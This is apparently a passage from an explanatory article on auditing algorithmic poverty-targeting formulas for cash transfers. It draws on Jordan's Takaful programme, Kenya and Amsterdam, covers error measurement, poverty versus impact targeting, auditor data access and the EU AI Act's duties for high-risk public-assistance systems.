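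A large part of the exclusion error of more than two thirds seems to have come from a shortage of places rather than from the formula. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for Takaful's 120,000 places. Officially, 15.7% of the population was poor in 2018, so even a perfect list covering 10% of households would have missed about 36% of the poor. At the 24.1% poverty rate that the planning ministry announced for early 2022, it would have missed about 59%. A lottery for the same number of places would have missed 90%. These figures are rough, because poverty rates count people rather than households and the assistance came from several programmes.

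### Losses outside the score

For each poor household that receives nothing, the auditor should find out at what stage it dropped out. In Jordan, the Takaful application form itself rejected applicants whose living expenses were too high for their stated income. The National Aid Fund, which runs the program, told Human Rights Watch that expenses could exceed income by about 20%, but applicants and one of the Fund's own employees said they couldn't exceed it at all.

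Abdelhameed earned 250 dinars a month at a coffee shop in Amman and had expenses of about 460, but he had to enter a lower figure for his expenses. Other people entered a higher income instead. That could keep them from getting the transfer, because the Fund ranks applicants by their stated income if it is higher than the formula's estimate.

Official records can make a household look richer or poorer than it is. One woman said that her brother, who was deep in debt, had sold his car but was still its registered owner. In the village of Burbaita, a community activist had six or seven other people's cars in his name so that their owners could apply for aid.

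Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for Takaful or other support. Because it did not choose the people at random, the interviews show how errors arise but not how common they are. An auditor can estimate how common they are by putting the same questions to a random sample. The answers could also help settle disputes about how the programme treats people. For example, according to a fact sheet from the World Bank, which helps fund the programme, applicants can see their score and the reasons for their exclusion, but a woman in East Amman told Human Rights Watch that the Fund had rejected her appeal without explaining why.

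### Comparison with simpler rules

The auditor should use the same households and budget to test simpler methods, such as a lottery, payments to everyone in the poorest areas, payments to families with young children, and a ten-question scorecard. In Togo's national simulation, a rule putting farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model. Narayanan also considers staff time, which few evaluations include. A slightly more accurate model may not be worth using if it is much harder to explain and officials have to spend longer on appeals.

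In Jordan, the most important alternative is a set of benefits for all children, older people and people with disabilities. Development Pathways estimated that a modest version would cost 280 million dinars in its first year and slightly more than 2% of national income by 2035. The World Bank puts the existing cash transfer programme's 2023 budget at 240 million dinars, or 0.7% of national income. The universal benefits would therefore cost a little more at first, but by 2035 they would take up about three times as large a share of national income.

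The World Bank also estimates that the existing transfer cut the poverty rate by 1.4 percentage points in 2021 and did more per dinar than any other programme in Jordan's budget. These estimates are good evidence for choosing the transfer over Jordan's other existing programmes, but they don't show how much a universal child benefit with the same budget would have reduced poverty.

### Before a new version goes live

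If the agency retrains its score, the auditor should test the old and new versions on the same households. Suppose a test sample includes 600 poor households. The old version misses 240 of them, or 40%, and the new one misses 222, or 37%. The new version adds 39 households that the old one missed and drops 21 that the old one selected. The margin of error for the improvement depends mainly on the 60 households that changed status:

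margin = 1.96 × √(39 + 21 − (39 − 21)² ÷ 600) ÷ 600 = 2.5 percentage points

The three-point improvement is therefore probably real. If the auditor had tested each version on a different sample of 600 poor households, the margin would have been 5.5 points and the result inconclusive. Clustering would widen both margins.

The agency should set its limits before it sees the results. The numbers in this table are only examples:

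| Test | Limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overall errors | Neither error rises at the planned coverage | Prevents a less accurate version from going live |
| Errors by group | No group's exclusion error rises by more than five points | Reveals harm that the average hides |
| Churn | No more than 10% of recipients lose aid because of the new version | Protects families from sudden losses |
| New mistakes | At least three corrections for every two new mistakes | Prevents changes that do little good |

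A tighter limit for groups might not work. If a group has 150 poor households in the sample and the versions disagree about 15 of them, the margin of error is about five points, so chance alone could easily push the result over a limit of two or three points.

A strict limit on churn can also keep a bad score in use. If the new version corrects many more mistakes than it makes, the agency could exceed the limit and phase out payments to the households that lose their places. Jordan's Fund says it keeps families on the programme for a year after a member finds a formal job, but one couple told Human Rights Watch that their payments had stopped for two months, and they blamed their son's temporary job.

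The people who build the score shouldn't have access to the test sample. If they could try 20 versions on it and submit the best, part of the apparent improvement would be luck. The sample needs new households every year, because living standards change. The auditor also has to check again after the new version is released, in case families change their answers in response.

The agency should keep a dated record of each version of the score, including the model, its training data, the cutoff, the test results and the dates of use. For each decision, it should keep the household's answers and the version that scored them. If a family appeals in June against a decision from March, officials can then repeat the calculation. These records are more important when the model changes often. The Fund refused to give Human Rights Watch the full list of Takaful's 57 indicators and their weights, saying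 that these were for internal use and "constantly changing". In Kenya, reporters could not establish which version of the premium formula was in use.

It is safer for the agency to run a new consumption survey on a fixed schedule, such as every three years, than to wait for the errors to rise visibly. If the errors grow by 1.7 points a year, as Aiken and colleagues found in four African countries, the increase would take more than three years to exceed the margin of error between two surveys with 600 poor households each.

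Events such as a recession, a change in a data source or a sudden shift in applicants' scores should trigger an earlier survey, and a jump in prices could too. High electricity use counts as a sign of wealth in Takaful's formula, and Jordan's fuel and electricity prices rose by almost 32% in the year to January 2023. If richer and poorer families cut their use by different amounts in response, the old weight on electricity may no longer be right.

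### Is poverty the right target?

All of these tests assume that aid should go to the poorest households. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) questioned this assumption using an experiment in rural western Kenya. GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Interviewers surveyed households there and in comparison villages between 9 and 31 months after the payments were due to start.

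Haushofer and colleagues had usable data on 4,749 households. They used a machine-learning method, generalised random forests, to predict from 16 ordinary traits, such as household size and major possessions, how much each household would consume without a cash transfer and how much the transfer would raise its consumption. The second prediction requires an experiment, or something close to one, because it depends on comparing similar households with and without the transfer.

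They then compared the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption per person and the half with the largest predicted gains. Some households were in both halves.

| | Poorest half | Half with the largest predicted gains |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the transfer, compared with the average | 31% lower | 25% higher |
| Increase in household consumption, compared with the average increase | about 20% smaller | about 31% larger |

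Household size was by far the best predictor of both consumption and gains. Larger households consumed more per person without the money and also gained more from it. Households with elderly or very young heads were more often among the poorest.

The choice between the two groups depends on how much more valuable an extra shilling is to a poorer household:

value of a transfer ≈ value of an extra shilling to the household × increase in its consumption

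Suppose an extra shilling is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Using the averages in the table, it is then worth about 1.8 times as much to the poorest half, but the other half gains about 1.6 times as many shillings, so the two groups benefit almost equally. Haushofer and colleagues did a more detailed calculation for individual households, using a different measure of welfare. They found that, for preferences in the usual range, the best list would include at least as many of the households with the largest gains as of the poorest households. In the 2025 journal version, they conclude that selecting on poverty alone was unattractive in this setting unless the decision-maker's preferences were extremely redistributive.

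This is one study of a single large payment, which families could invest, so the results may not apply to small monthly transfers. All the households had thatched roofs, so the study didn't compare the poor with the whole population. There was some evidence that the poorest gained more on an index of food security, although the index tends to show smaller gains in large households. Haushofer and colleagues also cite a study in Niger that found no trade-off between reaching the poor and reaching those who gain most. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly and sat on its board at the time of the 2022 paper.

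Selecting people by their expected gains could also be unfair. An elderly couple may gain less because they are too frail to start a business, which is a poor reason to deny them money for food. Consumption is a sensible benchmark for a programme meant to keep people fed. If the aim is to raise future earnings, an auditor should also ask for evidence about who gains, since some apparent inclusion errors may be good decisions.

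The choice of method matters more for predicting gains than for predicting consumption. When Haushofer and colleagues used ordinary regression to predict gains, the households selected gained much less than forecast. A ministry that relied on such forecasts would overestimate its programme's benefits.

### Who can audit, and with what access?

What an auditor can find depends on what the agency hands over.

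| What the auditor has | What the auditor can measure | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the method and a public survey | Approximate errors of a rebuilt formula, as in Kenya | The errors of the formula in use |
| The exact model and a survey | Errors of each version and churn between versions | Wrong registry answers and lost payments |
| The model, a survey, and matching registry and payment records | Errors of the programme as it operates | Errors in the survey's own answers |

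Journalists and academics can often do the first kind of audit, and the second if the agency publishes its model. The third requires someone with legal access to personal records, such as a national audit office or statistics bureau. A statistics bureau could match the records and give outside researchers a file without names. Alternatively, government staff could run outsiders' tests and return only totals, as city staff did for the journalists in Amsterdam.

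A vague description can make even the first kind impossible. The Jordanian government described Takaful's formula as sorting poor households into ten layers with 100 sub-layers each. Human Rights Watch showed this description to researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose research director, Alex Hanna, could not tell whether people had set the weights or an algorithm had learned them. The government also mentioned a World Bank simulation in which the method approximated households' poverty well, but gave no error rates.

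At the time, the World Bank was helping to fund Takaful and refine its formula, and planned to publish an evaluation of it in 2023. A funder's evaluation may be accurate, but outsiders need the data to check it. Human Rights Watch asked Jordan to publish the indicators, the weights, past error rates and the 2017–18 household survey. If the agency is worried that applicants will game the formula, it could still give the weights to an auditor in confidence.

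### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it, according to the wording in Statewatch's *Annex I*. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists among its examples systems that rank applications for income support when resources are limited, and systems that flag applications for a fraud check, even if a person makes the final decision. A tool like Amsterdam's would therefore count. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the Commission's guidelines on this part of the Act as a draft, so the details may change.

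Most of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems such as these do not apply yet, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports.

Article 27 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, requires public bodies, including benefit agencies, to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment could include a consumption survey and error rates for each group, but an agency could also describe the risks without measuring them.

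The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) may make it easier to measure errors by group. An auditor can't compare ethnic groups, for example, without knowing who belongs to each, and EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The Act it amends already allowed the companies and agencies that develop high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

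The Act covers AI systems, so it probably would not cover a short scorecard that a social worker adds up by hand. It also does not bind the African, Asian and Latin American governments that run most of the world's proxy means tests.

### Can an audit legitimise a bad system?

Narayanan argues that bias audits have drawn attention away from more basic questions, such as whether a system works, whether people can appeal and whether anyone should use it. Companies that sell hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors test whether its product can predict who will do a job well. Narayanan thinks such software already distracts from a hiring process that doesn't work, and that correcting the software's bias would not fix that process.

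An audit that measures exclusion error against consumption tests whether the score works, so this part of the criticism doesn't apply to it, but the rest does. A ministry could publish an exclusion error of 40%, point out that this is normal for a proxy means test, and treat the question of whether to use one as settled.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to stop ranking people and move to universal benefits. For as long as the government uses the formula, it also wants a published audit every year that reports the exclusion error, the reasons for the errors, the steps taken to correct them and any changes to the weights. It evidently believes it can demand better audits without accepting the system.

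The National Aid Fund replied that no single indicator rules a family out, except a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that about a quarter of recipients own cars. The World Bank said it supports universal social protection but has to consider each country's finances, and described Takaful as one of Jordan's most cost-effective programmes against poverty. Both replies are about how well the programme uses a limited budget. Neither addresses the objection that people have a right to support whatever their rank, and making the scores more accurate wouldn't resolve it.

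It is unclear whether audits delay deeper reform, and Narayanan concedes that the claim is hard to test. In Amsterdam, poor results in a pilot helped end the project, while Kenya's health authority defended its formula after a critical audit. Jordan has extended its system since the Human Rights Watch report, though nothing suggests that an audit caused the expansion. In 2024, the government approved a plan to use the registry that ranks Takaful applicants for five more services, including health insurance and energy support, according to the World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024). The social development ministry was also due to launch a new social registry by June 2026, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*.

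Using one ranking for several services makes each mistake more serious. Suppose six programmes each miss 40% of poor households. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 0.4% of poor households would miss out on all six, compared with 40% if the programmes all used the same score and cutoff. An auditor who checked each programme separately would find the same exclusion error in both cases, so the audit should also count how many poor households receive nothing from any programme.

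An agency can make it harder to use an audit as a seal of approval by announcing in advance which results would lead it to abandon the score. For example, it could promise to switch to a simpler rule unless the score beats that rule by more than the margin of error.
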